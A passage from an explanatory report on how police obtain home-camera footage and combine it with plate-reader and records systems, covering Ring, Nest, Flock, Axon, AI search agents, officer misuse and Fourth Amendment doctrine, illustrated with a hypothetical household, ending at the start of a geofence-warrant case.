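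In *Amazon Ring's New Indoor Surveillance Drone Is Not Compatible with Privacy*, Guariglia and Budington (2026) explain that the buyer decides whether to have a drone and that it follows preset paths. Other people in the house have less say. If Denise bought one and Beth set off the back-door sensor at one in the morning, the drone could film Beth and any friend she had brought home. Irene might pass in front of it in her nightclothes. Beth and Irene would each have to ask Denise to change the path or leave the drone in its dock. Under Search Party's present rules, none of the footage would go into a neighbour's search, because Ring limits those searches to outdoor cameras.

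### What one account would allow

The Hallorans' street shows where the present features stop. The answers below assume that Denise pays for the features she needs.

| Question | Can someone get the answer today? | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| When did a woman in a blue tunic come to the Hallorans' door? | Yes, Denise can, with Video Search | Nothing |
| Is it the same woman each week, and what is her name? | Yes, once Denise turns on Familiar Faces and labels Joan | Denise has to know the name already |
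| Which neighbours' cameras filmed Walt's dog? | Partly | Each owner decides whether to tell Walt |
| Which neighbours' cameras filmed Joan? | No | Ring offers no search for a person across accounts |
| Why does Joan come on Tuesdays? | Possibly, if Alexa+ can reach both the video and Greg's email | Somebody has to link the accounts and ask |

The fourth question needs a decision by Ring, while the fifth needs only decisions by Denise and Greg. If Denise links her Ring account to Alexa and Greg links his inbox, one assistant can reach both the Tuesday clips and the clinic's emails. Each could do so for an ordinary reason, such as checking who is at the door or answering mail by voice, without thinking about Irene's treatment. Irene has no account involved, so she has no setting she can change to stop them.

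## How do police obtain data from home devices?

Suppose a driver hits Walt's parked car at 10:30 on Tuesday and drives off. Denise's doorbell may have filmed the driver's car, along with Joan arriving to treat Irene. A detective who wants the video can ask Denise in person, post a request in Ring's app or go to Ring with a legal order. If somebody's life were in danger, the detective could ask Ring for the video without an order. Some police forces also run monitoring centres that show live video from cameras that their owners have connected.

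| Route | Who decides | Who is told | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer asks at the door | Denise | Denise | Whatever the officer writes down |
| Request through Ring's app | Denise | Ring users in the area | A public post, and a log of any video sent |
| Legal order served on Ring | The court or agency behind the order, though Ring can object | Denise, before Ring hands anything over, with some exceptions | The order, and an entry in Ring's published totals |
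| Emergency request to Ring | Ring | Denise, usually afterwards | The request form |
| Live feed to a police centre | Denise, when she connects the camera | Denise | Depends on what the centre records |

None of these routes requires anyone to ask Joan's permission or tell her afterwards. Denise can refuse to share a video, but police can still take a warrant to Amazon, as EFF pointed out when Ring first introduced end-to-end encryption.

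Even if a Nest owner wants Google to give police a video, Google requires a legal order except in an emergency, according to its *Requests for User Information FAQs*. The owner can instead download the data and give it to police.

### Ring's police programme since 2016

Ring began courting police departments as early as 2016. It gave officers discount codes for promoting its cameras, according to WBUR's *Ring says police partnerships help solve crimes*. Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told WBUR that a resident couldn't know whether an officer recommending a camera was worried about crime or hoping to earn a free device. Participating departments could also see maps of active cameras until 2019.

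After Amazon bought Ring in 2018, police could ask for video through Neighbors, Ring's app for local safety news. An officer selected an area on a map, and the system emailed every Ring user inside it. In 2020, US police departments made more than 20,000 requests for video from Ring and other home cameras, according to Washington Post figures cited by WBUR. In 2021, Ring replaced the emails with public posts called Requests for Assistance. ITPro's *Amazon's Ring now requires police to request doorbell videos publicly* quotes Ring saying that anyone could then look up a department's past requests on its profile.

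About 2,600 police departments had partnerships with Ring by 2023. In January 2024 Ring shut down Request for Assistance, the tool police used to ask Ring users for footage. Police could still post safety tips and updates, according to the notice quoted in Techdirt's *Ring Breaks Up With Law Enforcement* (2024). Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, had left by then. He returned in 2025, and that April Ring announced a partnership with Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. Community Requests, which replaced Request for Assistance, began in September.

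On 16 October 2025, Ring (2025) announced that it would also open Community Requests to police departments using software from Flock Safety, best known for its licence plate readers. Nova, one of the two Flock products involved, combines plate records with information from data brokers and public sources, according to Smalley's *Ring to partner with Flock*. Doorbell video would therefore have entered a system built to link records.

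The companies cancelled the plan on 12 February 2026, four days after the Super Bowl. Ring (2026) said the connection had never launched and no customer's video had gone to Flock. Flock confirmed both points in a statement quoted in Police1's *Ring cancels planned Flock Safety integration*. Neither company mentioned the public anger over the advertisement, but the timing strongly suggests that the anger played a part.

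The cancellation affected only Flock. Community Requests still ran through Axon in late 2026, and police departments were still joining Neighbors. The department in Fond du Lac, Wisconsin, joined in August (Raflik, 2026, *Fond du Lac Police offering "Ring Neighbors" platform*). To request video, a department needs both a Neighbors account and an account with Axon Evidence, Axon's online storage service for police evidence. The 2,600 partnerships of 2023 are therefore a poor guide to how many departments can use the new system.

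### A Community Request, step by step

To look for the car that hit Walt's, a Columbus detective would fill in a form in Axon Evidence with the type of incident, the period of video wanted, a map of the area, their contact details and an investigation code. Only city and county police and fire departments can make requests, and only for their own investigations, according to Ring's *Getting started with Community Requests*.

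Before the request appears in the app, a review checks its wording against Ring's posting rules. Under those rules, set out in Ring's *Community Request*, the detective can't ask about vague suspicious activity. A description of a suspect can't rely on race, height, age and sex alone, and must include two distinctive features, such as clothing or a vehicle. The review doesn't replace a judge's decision about whether police have good reason to search.

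Once Ring publishes the request, the detective can't edit or delete it. Denise gets an email and a phone notification. She can search her own recordings for "blue sedan", so police don't have to run the search or watch hours of video. Denise chooses which clips to send, and they go straight to Axon Evidence.

If Denise ignores the request, the detective doesn't learn that she saw it or that she has a camera. If she shares a clip, Ring automatically gives the detective her home address and the email address on her account, and she can't take the clip back. If the car passed as Joan was ringing the bell, police would have a dated video of Joan at a known address.

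Joan would have little chance of removing the recording. Amazon (2025) told Senator Markey that people who appear in someone else's recording should contact the camera's owner. Denise could delete her own copy, but the police department controls access to the copy in Axon Evidence.

Owners have 60 days to respond, the same as Ring's default storage period in the United States. If the detective posts the request a week after the crash, Denise's video will be deleted a week before the deadline unless she has changed the storage period. The post remains visible after the deadline.

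Ring describes the audience for these posts inconsistently. In February 2026 it said that every request was publicly posted and searchable, but in its instructions for police it says that it shows requests only to residents of the chosen area, who can pass them on. The difference matters for oversight because a journalist can count a department's requests only if people outside the area can find them.

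### Legal orders served on the company

Police can bypass Denise by going to Ring, which accepts orders only through an Amazon website called ALERT. With a subpoena, a demand for records that often needs no judge's approval, they can get the owner's name, address, email, billing details and some information about how the owner uses the service. Ring requires a search warrant, which a judge has to approve, before it hands over video.

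Ring says it objects to overly broad demands, such as a subpoena for the locations of every Ring device in a city. Nest's *Transparency Report* describes a similar review of warrants for camera footage. Both companies can try to narrow a request, but they must comply with a valid order.

Ring tells the owner before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids it or there are clear signs that the owner has used Ring's products illegally. Google also does not notify the user when the law forbids it, but does so after the ban ends.

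Police can also ask a company to preserve records while they prepare an order. Ring keeps preserved data for 90 days and can extend this once, to 180 days. If police made the request on the last day of Denise's 60-day storage period, a copy of Tuesday's video could be kept for 240 days after Joan's visit. Ring promises to notify owners before it discloses data but doesn't mention notifying them when it preserves a video.

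Ring is introducing TAKE, which changes what police can obtain with a warrant. A Ring spokesperson said the company would hand over encrypted video files, according to TechSpot's *Ring rolls out new privacy-focused encryption* (2026).

### Emergency requests

Ring can give police a video without a warrant or the owner's permission if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The police describe the emergency on a form, and Ring decides, without needing a judge's prior approval, whether the danger justifies disclosure. Ring normally tells the owner afterwards, but makes exceptions, such as when it believes that notice could be dangerous or "counterproductive".

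Amazon first revealed how often Ring gave police videos in emergencies in a July 2022 letter. Ring had disclosed 11 videos in the first half of that year, according to Fortune (2022). Amazon said Ring had judged in good faith each time that there was imminent danger, but it didn't identify the videos, so outsiders couldn't check any of the decisions. Senator Markey told The Intercept (2022) that Amazon and Ring had lost the benefit of the doubt.

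Google reserves the same power over Nest video, but in July 2022 it told 9to5Google (2022) that it had never used this power. Both figures are more than four years old, so they can't show how often either company makes emergency disclosures now.

### Live feeds

With Community Requests, Denise decides whether to share footage for each incident, but she agrees to a live feed only once, when she connects the camera. After that, police can watch even when there has been no crime, and would see Joan arrive every Tuesday.

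In November 2020, local media reported that Jackson, Mississippi, would test a system from the company Fusus. According to EFF, Fusus reportedly installs a small device on the owner's network that finds cameras there and sends their live video to a police centre. Participation was voluntary. Reports suggested that the system could include Ring cameras, but Ring told EFF that it was not involved in the pilot. In principle, then, an owner could connect a camera to police without the manufacturer's involvement.

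Fusus is now part of Axon's business. Black Enterprise's *Ring Changes Course, Will Allow Law Enforcement Access To Personal Camera Footage* reports that Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, discussed both the Ring partnership and the Fusus network at the company's 2025 conference. Axon therefore both runs a system for live feeds and stores the clips that Ring owners share.

*Google's breakthrough in the Nancy Guthrie case is raising uncomfortable questions* (Lutz, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Ring was exploring a feature that would let owners stream live video directly to police. Ring's current instructions for Community Requests cover only recorded clips.

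### The Nancy Guthrie footage

The Guthrie case instead raised the question of how much video a company can recover after the owner, and even the police, believe it is gone. Guthrie, 84, went missing on 1 February 2026, and somebody had removed the Nest doorbell from her front door.

The sheriff, Chris Nanos, said that the camera had disconnected, that its software had detected motion about half an hour later and that new data had overwritten the video. The FBI released the footage nine days after her disappearance. Its director, Kash Patel, said it came from "residual data" but didn't explain how investigators had recovered it (The Public's Radio, 2026).

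Google didn't explain to reporters how the Nest Cam footage in the kidnap case was recovered, and its published documents contain only general clues. Nest's privacy pages state that deleted data may remain in backups, or that Google may keep it longer for legal reasons, according to Android Authority's *Nest Cam footage recovered in kidnap case sparks privacy fears* (2026).

Brian Stelter of CNN gave the fullest account of the recovery, citing unnamed law-enforcement sources. They told him that Google had taken several days to recover the data and that investigators hadn't known whether the attempt would succeed.

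Outside experts could only suggest explanations. Jim Jones, who directs the digital forensics programme at George Mason University, told NPR that Google's cloud probably received the video even though Guthrie had no subscription. He said Google might move such data to a separate storage area before deleting or overwriting it. He added that removing a camera can help preserve its existing recordings, because it stops producing new video to replace them.

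Police could ask for non-subscribers' video in many ordinary cases if Google routinely keeps it for days, but similar recoveries may be rare if this video survived only because nothing had overwritten it. The days of work that Stelter described fit the second explanation better, but Google would have to explain its storage system to settle the matter. Neither Lutz nor The Public's Radio reported whether investigators had used a warrant, an emergency request or the family's consent.

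Ring says it stores nothing without a subscription or free trial, so a Ring doorbell in Guthrie's situation should have left no recording for police to recover.

### How often companies hand over data

In 2019, how often Ring gave police data depended on the type of legal order. It handed over some or all of the requested data for 79% of search warrants but only 43% of subpoenas, based on the counts in its *Law Enforcement Information Requests*.

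| Legal demand to Ring in 2019 | Total | Everything requested | Part of it | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrants | 536 | 287 | 136 | 113 |
| Subpoenas | 162 | 48 | 22 | 92 |
| Other court orders | 9 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Requests from outside the US | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The table leaves out US national-security requests, which companies may report only in broad ranges. Ring reported between 0 and 249 such requests for 2019.

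Legal demands to Ring rose 65% in 2021, and more than 85% of them were search warrants, according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Police also asked Ring to preserve data 2,774 times that year. In the first half of 2023, Ring received more than 2,000 requests and handed over video in 40% of cases. These figures predate Community Requests and wouldn't include videos that owners chose to share.

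Google's totals are much larger but less informative about home devices, because they also cover Gmail, YouTube and Google's other services. Governments around the world made 236,520 requests in the first half of 2024, covering 510,794 accounts, and Google disclosed some information in 82% of cases, according to Google's *Global requests for user information*. Requests had nearly tripled since the first half of 2019. Google counts a case as a disclosure if it provides any data, so police may have received only a subscriber's name in some of those cases.

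Nest once published separate figures. *Smart Home Surveillance* (Dissent, 2018) cites a report by the journalist Thomas Brewster that governments had sent Nest about 300 requests for data since 2015. That figure is now eight years old and there are many more cameras, so it is mainly of historical interest.

### Do doorbell cameras reduce or solve crime?

Police and Ring often say that doorbell cameras prevent crime and help solve it, but good evidence about doorbells is hard to find. WBUR cites a 2020 Urban Institute study that found cameras reduce property crime, especially vehicle theft. WBUR doesn't describe the cameras or how the researchers compared places with and without them. The results might not apply to doorbell cameras if, for example, the cameras studied were in car parks.

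Individual stories are even less useful. Chelsea Binns, who teaches criminal justice at John Jay College in New York, told WBUR that burglars had broken into every house on her block except hers. She credits her cameras and the signs advertising them. She may be right, but the burglars might have chosen her neighbours instead, in which case her cameras protected her without reducing the number of burglaries. A study of deterrence therefore has to count crime in the surrounding streets as well as at the homes with cameras.

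Ring's main example of video requests helping to solve crimes is the December 2025 shooting near Brown University, where it says a shared video helped police find a key witness. This case shows that doorbell video can help, but not how often it does. To measure that, researchers would need Ring or Axon to publish how many requests brought in video and how many of those led to an arrest. They would also need to compare these cases with similar crimes for which police made no request, since police may use the app mainly when a case is serious and they are already putting more effort into it.

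More video can also create more work for police. Lam Thuy Vo, a journalist who investigated Ring's partnerships with police, found one officer with more than 10,000 email alerts from Ring's Neighbors app. Many posts on the app were about people residents considered suspicious, such as someone walking up to a house.

### The arguments over police access

The main argument for letting police request video through an app is speed. Officers already go from house to house asking for video after a hit-and-run, and Ring (2025) presents Community Requests as a faster way to do this. The app can reach Denise at work, while an officer at the door would have to come back. *Smile, You're on Neighborhood Watch* points out that sending clips directly to an evidence store also helps establish the chain of custody, the record of who has handled a piece of evidence. Prosecutors may need that record if a defendant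 claims that somebody altered the video.

Civil-liberties groups object that private cameras can give police a surveillance network they could not have built without public debate. EFF calls this a loophole, because households buy the cameras and no elected council has to approve the network. In *Amazon Ring Cashes in on Techno-Authoritarianism and Mass Surveillance*, EFF also objects that police have used Ring footage to spy on protesters. Vo adds that cameras are more common in richer, often whiter neighbourhoods, so the app gives those residents' complaints more weight with police.

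The comparison with knocking on doors works well for one crash on one street, but less well across a city. Knocking takes time, which used to limit how often police asked, and the app largely removes that limit. Bankston and Soltani measured the same loss of practical obscurity for tracking cars. But a Community Request, unlike a knock on the door, leaves a public post that the department can't delete. If outsiders can search these posts, the current system is easier to monitor than the private emails Ring sent before 2021.

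Fewer protections apply after police receive a video. In 2022 Markey said Amazon had admitted that it had no policies to restrict how police used Ring footage, require them to secure it or stop them from keeping it forever. Under Community Requests, the department that asked for the clip decides who can see it.

### Immigration enforcement

That control over access is one reason people worry about US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Ring's rules bar ICE, as a federal agency, from posting a Community Request, and bar local police from posting one on its behalf. But if Columbus police had obtained Denise's clip for their own investigation, these posting rules wouldn't stop them from passing it to ICE.

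Shortly after the Flock cancellation, the Democratic congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi (2026) asked Ring how it responded to ICE and US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), and requested copies of any contracts with federal agencies. His letter raises the possibility that these agencies use Ring data but cites no case in which they have. Before Halloween 2026, the campaign group Fight for the Future advised Americans to turn off their Ring cameras. The group's *Ring = ICE* points to Axon's business ties with CBP, but those ties don't show that border officers can open a city police department's evidence.

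The evidence about Flock is stronger. Smalley cites reports that immigration agencies used its licence plate system to find undocumented people. These reports explain why Flock's planned partnership with Ring alarmed campaigners, but they concern plate readers, not home cameras. The partnership was cancelled, and no Ring customer's video reached Flock through it.

Federal agencies can still serve legal orders on Ring directly. With a valid subpoena, ICE could get the name and address behind a Ring account, but it would need a warrant to get video, except in an emergency. Ring's 2019 figures group demands by type of order, not by agency, so readers can't tell from them whether any came from immigration authorities.

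## How do police systems combine it with other records?

Denise's video of the hit-and-run shows a blue sedan, the time and Joan at the door. If she sends it to the Columbus detective, police software can add where other cameras have recorded the sedan, who owns it and what the department already knows about that person. The same searches would work on Joan's car if it were parked in view. A number plate can be matched directly to a registered owner, while the methods described earlier struggle to identify a woman on a porch.

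### The software

A police department keeps its information in several systems. For example, the records management system holds crime and arrest reports, while the dispatch system logs 911 calls and the officers sent to them. An officer who wants everything on one address often has to search each system separately.

Several companies want to replace this with a single search. *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police* (Stanley and Yu, 2026), a paper from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes Flock, Axon and Motorola Solutions as competing to run the software at the centre of police departments. All three already sell plate readers and record systems, so each can offer to connect its own products.

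| Product | What goes in | What a search returns | Whose records it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlockOS | Plate reads, public and private video, drones, gunshot alerts, dispatch and crime records | Alerts, and vehicles' movements on a map | The department's, and those other agencies share |
| Flock Nova | Crime, dispatch and jail records, plate reads, public records, open-source material | People, vehicles, addresses and cases linked to the search term | The department's, and those other agencies share |
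| Axon Fusus | Live video from many makes of camera, body cameras, drones, plate reads | Vehicles or people matching a description, and a plate's past sightings | The department's, plus cameras whose owners have signed an agreement |

Nova comes closest to the record linkage described earlier. An officer types in a name, phone number, address or vehicle and sees what is connected to it. Flock Safety's *Why Public Safety Needs a New Kind of Platform* (2025) gives the example of a detective who starts with part of a name and within five minutes has found a vehicle, an address and three open cases. The example comes from an advertisement and is not a documented investigation. Nova searches databases in place instead of copying them into one, so an officer can consult another department's records without anyone sending a file.

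In May 2025, the news site 404 Media's *License Plate Reader Company Flock Is Building a Massive People Lookup Tool* reported, based on leaked company audio, that Flock wanted police to be able to "jump from LPR [licence plate reader] to person" with help from data brokers and data stolen in breaches. Flock objected that the report relied on rumours and early discussions, and announced that its Nova tool would not supply stolen data. Flock Safety's *Correcting the Record* (2025) also confirms, however, that Nova would supply public records and plate reads. Flock had therefore dropped the stolen data but still aimed to link plates to people, and its advertising a few weeks later promised that "a plate hit becomes a suspect list."

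The number of departments using Nova is unclear. San Diego police signed up for a free one-year trial in December 2025, after which Nova would cost $230,000 a year. By April 2026 they had not switched it on and no longer planned to, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On an undated page, Flock still invites departments to join a waiting list, and in December 2026 its website menu listed FlockOS but not Nova.

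San Diego requires its city council and a privacy board to review new surveillance technology. The police decided that their contract for Nova was exempt because Nova only analyses data from technology the city had already approved, and the board learned of the contract from Axios. Under that reading, a city can combine data from its cameras and databases without public debate, as long as it has already approved each one.

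Axon Fusus, the live-video system from the last section, also runs software on the box it installs at the camera owner's premises. Police departments can give these boxes to local shops for free. Software on the box can search the video for a type of car or shirt colour, even if the camera has no such feature. Charley Moore, an Axon product manager, told a meeting at Stanford in February 2026 that Fusus did not recognise faces "today".

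In Stanford Law School's *Charley Moore* (2026), Moore describes a hit-and-run much like the one on the Hallorans' street. The victims had a picture of the other car. Officers entered its plate, looked up where Axon's plate readers had previously recorded it, and saw the car on a traffic camera as it turned into a car park. They caught the driver within 20 minutes and recovered drugs worth $80,000. An officer said the case would probably have gone unsolved otherwise. Axon chose this example, so it shows what the system can do when it works well. It also shows how useful one clear picture of a plate can be to police, and a doorbell camera could supply that picture.

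### What AI agents add

Police can look up a known plate without AI, but they need it to search by description or to find patterns nobody has specified. Flock's FreeForm search accepts ordinary phrases, and police have used it at least hundreds of times to look for people instead of cars, according to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*. One officer searched for a "person on skateboard", and some searches mentioned race. Pedestrians would hardly expect a plate reader to record details such as a hat.

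TRULEO sells police an AI agent that analyzes license plate records on its own. In a press release, the company says the agent can find cars travelling together, spot drug convoys, detect departures from someone's usual routine and trace linked vehicles after a driver abandons a car. Its other agents analyze jail calls, search several databases at once and write case summaries. The software runs inside the police department. It cites the records behind its answers, which should make mistakes easier to catch if an investigator opens the citations.

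TRULEO says hundreds of agencies use its agents, and that work which took hours now takes seconds. As evidence, the release cites an analyst in Arizona who says the agent searched for seven licence plates almost instantly, when she would have had to type each one into two systems. That is convenient, but it probably saved minutes rather than hours, and it doesn't show whether the agent can recognise a drug convoy.

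Finding convoys is much harder, because ordinary drivers also travel together. If Greg and a neighbour leave for work at the same time, plate readers will record their cars a few seconds apart every weekday. If an agent checked half a million cars and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would flag 50 innocent drivers, however many traffickers it also found. The release contains no error rate, so a department would have to measure it itself.

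Other products deal with material that police already have but can't get through. Longeye was working with 12 agencies to test a system that searches jail calls, interviews and police video for useful moments, according to Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing*. Its chief executive says about 70% of investigators lack the time to review all their digital evidence. He or she has a product to sell, but the figure is consistent with the FBI's trouble with the Capitol riot video. Axon's Draft One, which San Francisco police were piloting, drafts police reports from body-camera audio. It doesn't link records, but an error that an officer misses in the draft could turn up in every later search of the report.

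In *Statement of Chad A. Marlow* (2026), Chad Marlow of the ACLU argues that AI made mass plate reading useful. He says Flock's cameras make more than 20 billion scans a month, or about 57 for each person in the country. Reading one month's scans at one a second would take more than 2,000 people a year. Marlow gives the example of a driver whose car is near a church every Tuesday evening, when Alcoholics Anonymous meets there. Joan's car near the Hallorans' house every Tuesday morning would form a similar pattern. Both examples are hypothetical. An analyst who already suspected the driver could find either pattern with a spreadsheet, but an agent could look for such patterns among drivers nobody suspects.

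### The search for the Brown University gunman

On 13 December 2025, a gunman killed two people at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island, and two days later he killed a professor from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Ring and Flock have each cited the case as a success, so it is useful for examining what each type of record contributed.

Cameras around the campus had recorded the suspect walking through the neighbourhood for hours before the attack. By Tuesday, police were searching "terabytes" of data and asking residents for more, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Law enforcement presents new footage of shooting suspect in Tuesday press conference* (2025). None of this data gave police the name of the suspect, who wore a medical mask, used a phone that was hard to trace and switched the plates on his rental cars. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) concluded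 that AI surveillance had been of little use early on.

The breakthrough came from a man called John in the police affidavit. He had met the suspect in a bathroom of the engineering building shortly before the attack, and he wrote on Reddit that police should look for a grey Nissan, possibly a rental. Police learned of the post on 16 December. Until then they had not connected any vehicle with the gunman, according to the affidavit as reported in Fortune (2025).

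| Source | What it gave investigators |
|---|---|
| Neighbourhood cameras | The suspect's appearance and route on foot |
| John's tip | A grey Nissan |
| Further video | The model and its Florida plates |
| Flock's plate readers | 14 sightings of the car in Providence before the shooting |
| Car rental company | The suspect's real name, and video that matched the footage from campus |

Investigators then followed the trail to a storage unit in New Hampshire, where they found the suspect dead on 18 December. The 14 sightings come from the affidavit, as reported by CBS News. WBUR's (2025) timeline puts the first no later than 1 December, so the car had been in the plate data for almost two weeks before the attack, but nobody knew to look for it. An AI agent could have listed every out-of-state car that kept returning to the area, but a university neighbourhood in December must have many of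 those.

Flock's claim therefore holds up, as long as John gets credit for the lead. It is less clear how Ring's claim that a shared video helped police find a key witness fits these events. If Ring means John, the video may have helped police locate him, but according to the affidavit, they first heard about the car through his post.

### Officers who looked up people they knew

Police officers can use automated licence plate readers (ALPRs) to follow a former girlfriend's car as well as a murderer's. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing two cities over plate readers, keeps a public list of abuses and errors called *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), which contained 279 incidents by December 2026. In Lufkin, Texas, prosecutors charged an officer with 100 felonies after he allegedly searched more than 10,000 times for an ex-girlfriend and people she knew. A deputy in Indiana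 faces more than 400 charges over some 6,000 searches. In San Jose, an officer lost his job after allegedly tracking a victim of domestic violence for her abuser. The list also includes a Columbus officer who was suspended in September while his department investigated hundreds of searches for a single plate.

The 279 incidents aren't all proven, and some concern a city's settings or a technical fault rather than an officer's conduct. They also can't show how common abuse is, because most came to light only when somebody looked. The Washington Post had found nearly 50 accused or charged officers by early August, as Rankin and Lauer (2026) report in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better about (not) giving your license plate*. By late September the count had reached at least 100 police employees, according to Slashdot's *Five Police Officers Criminally Charged for Misusing Flock Cameras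 in Indianapolis* (2026). It probably rose because reporters and police chiefs had started to check, not because misuse doubled in seven weeks.

The sheriff's office in Hall County, Georgia, reviewed 758 Flock searches and flagged 85, or 11%, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026). This is one of the few figures that include the total number of searches reviewed. Some of the 85 turned out to be legitimate, so fewer than 11% of the searches reviewed were improper.

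Many searches are impossible to judge afterwards because officers enter vague or meaningless reasons for them. In Norfolk, Virginia, officers gave the reason as "cj", "stolen" or "inv" for almost a third of 230,000 searches, and one officer repeatedly typed "la la la la".

Company staff may also be able to view the data. Stanley and Yu report that a resident of Dunwoody, Georgia, obtained documents indicating that Flock employees regularly watched live video there, including from a gymnastics area at a Jewish community centre. Flock tells customers that its employees see their data only for support or maintenance, under tight controls.

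### Searches for immigration agents

Local police have also searched Flock's camera network on behalf of ICE. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* describes officers around the country entering "immigration" as the reason for a search, or helping with other ICE investigations. Flock denies having a contract with ICE. That is consistent with the report, because ICE doesn't need its own account if a local officer will look up a plate for it. If a town refuses to work with ICE, its camera data may still reach the agency through a police department in another state.

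The same sharing lets police search for people who have gone to places where their conduct is legal. According to the Institute for Justice, a woman's abusive partner asked a Texas sheriff's deputy to search for her after she had allegedly had a medication abortion, and the deputy searched 83,000 cameras.

### Wrong cars and wrong conclusions

Plate readers sometimes misread a plate or match it against an outdated list of stolen cars. The Institute for Justice (2026) found at least 27 cases since 2018 in which such errors led police to stop innocent people. In nearly two-thirds of them, officers pointed guns before they noticed the mistake. CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong* verified more than a dozen incidents of wrongful stops and misuse. These numbers are tiny compared with billions of scans, but they include only cases that reached the press or a court, which brief stops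 rarely do.

Lindsey Isaacs's case raises a more serious concern about record linkage, because the camera seems to have worked properly. A Flock reader photographed her Dodge Durango about three miles from a crash in Florida that killed three people. The car in the crash was also a Durango, but a witness had described it as maroon and hers was black. Police arrested her anyway. She spent 13 days in jail, three of them in solitary confinement, before prosecutors dropped the charges, according to Figueroa (2026), in *U.S. Senators raise privacy alarms over nationwide AI camera network*.

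In the match formula, the make and location were weak evidence for a match, since many people drive Durangos and anyone living nearby might pass that camera, while the colour was evidence against one. A more accurate camera would not have helped Isaacs, because someone still had to give the witness's description its proper weight.

### The Senate hearing and Flock's changes

Isaacs told her story to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 23 September 2026. Its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, and its senior Democrat, Richard Durbin, expressed alarm about the cameras. Hawley had invited the chief executives of Flock, Axon, Motorola Solutions and Verkada, a maker of security cameras, but all four declined. Verkada said that it has no national network and that customers can see only their own data, according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026). The other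 three companies did not answer Roll Call's questions.

Ross Teeple, the sheriff of Pinal County, Arizona, was one of the most damaging witnesses. He said that when he asked Flock about people who were clearly visible in its pictures, the company told him the resolution was too low to recognise anyone, even though he was looking at pictures in which he could recognise people. He then ended the contract with Flock. Katie Britt, a Republican senator from Alabama, said she had seen the cameras help save people in her state and had also seen them abused there. By then, House members had introduced at least four bills, including one to stop federal agencies from buying plate-reading or face-recognition systems that track people.

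Flock had already announced changes in August. According to Rankin and Lauer, by 1 January 2027 every police customer must use a tool that locks out officers whose searches look abnormal, and officers must enter a case code before each search. Departments can choose which offences outsiders may search their data for, so they could exclude immigration. Flock is also cutting its standard storage period from 30 days to seven, with exceptions for evidence in a case. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice called the changes "window dressing" because police would still decide whom to search for. The ACLU thought the shorter storage period might help.

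The storage period would affect how much plate reads reveal about Joan. Thirty days of reads include at least four Tuesdays, enough to show that she visits the same street every week, while seven days include only one. But with a seven-day limit, the Brown investigators would have lost some of their evidence. When they learned about the Nissan on 16 December, the sighting from 1 December would have been gone, though they would still have had those from 12 December, the day before the attack.

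On 2 December 2026, Flock announced that it was cutting 391 jobs, 28% of its staff, after growing more slowly than it expected. It also promised that within weeks it would have another product to prevent misuse, but did not explain how the product would work.

### How much comes from the home?

Most of the data in these systems comes from police cameras and police files. The evidence that home devices contribute is uneven.

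| Home record | Evidence that it reaches police platforms |
|---|---|
| Doorbell clips that owners share | Good: Community Requests sends them to Axon Evidence |
| Live video from a house | Some: residents can connect cameras to Fusus by written agreement |
| Ring video in Flock's systems | None through the planned partnership, which never launched |
| Voice recordings, thermostat readings and device logs | None: Flock and Axon don't list them as inputs |

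Even the first row doesn't include the number of clips that arrive. At the Stanford meeting, Moore's host asked how feeds from places such as Ring cameras and petrol stations reach the police. Moore talked about shops and later said that homeowners can sign agreements too, but didn't mention Ring or give a number. Stanley and Yu say only that doorbell owners "sometimes" submit video.

The last row has an exception. Police files can include data extracted from a suspect's phone or cloud accounts, and that data might include Alexa recordings or saved doorbell clips. It would enter the system as part of one investigation, though, not as a regular feed from the home.

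## When does a government need a warrant?

Ring asks for a warrant before it gives police Denise's video, except in an emergency. Ring could relax that rule, and Congress could amend the statute behind it, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, but the Constitution is much harder to change. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police normally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. A judge can issue a warrant only if there is probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will find evidence, and the warrant has to describe what police may search. The Fourth Amendment doesn't require a warrant if police haven't carried out a "search", so many surveillance cases depend on what counts as one.

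### Records in a company's hands

From the 1970s, courts usually held that police did not carry out a Fourth Amendment search when they got someone's records from a company. This rule, called the third-party doctrine, comes from two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no Fourth Amendment right in the bank's copies of his cheques and deposit slips, because he had taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it held the same for the numbers someone dials on a landline. Companies hold most of the records of the Hallorans' Tuesday, so a strict version of the doctrine would leave the family with little constitutional protection.

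The Court narrowed the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained, without a warrant, records of the phone masts that Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this was a search. It reasoned that a log of a phone's positions reveals far more than a deposit slip, and that people don't really choose to share the log because they can hardly manage without a phone. But the decision covered only requests for seven days of data or more, and left open whether police need a warrant for a shorter period. It also left *Miller* and *Smith* in force.

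### The credit union robbery

On 20 May 2019, a man with a gun took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police couldn't identify him, but he had apparently been talking on a phone as he approached, so they obtained a geofence warrant, a court order for data on every device in a given area during a given time. It required Google to find the phones within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery, using Location History, the older version of Timeline that Google kept on its own servers. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

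Google and law enforcement had worked out a procedure in three steps:

| Step | What Google handed over | Users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positions inside the circle during one hour, without names | 19 |
| 2 | Positions anywhere during two hours, without names | 9 |
| 3 | Names and contact details | 3 |

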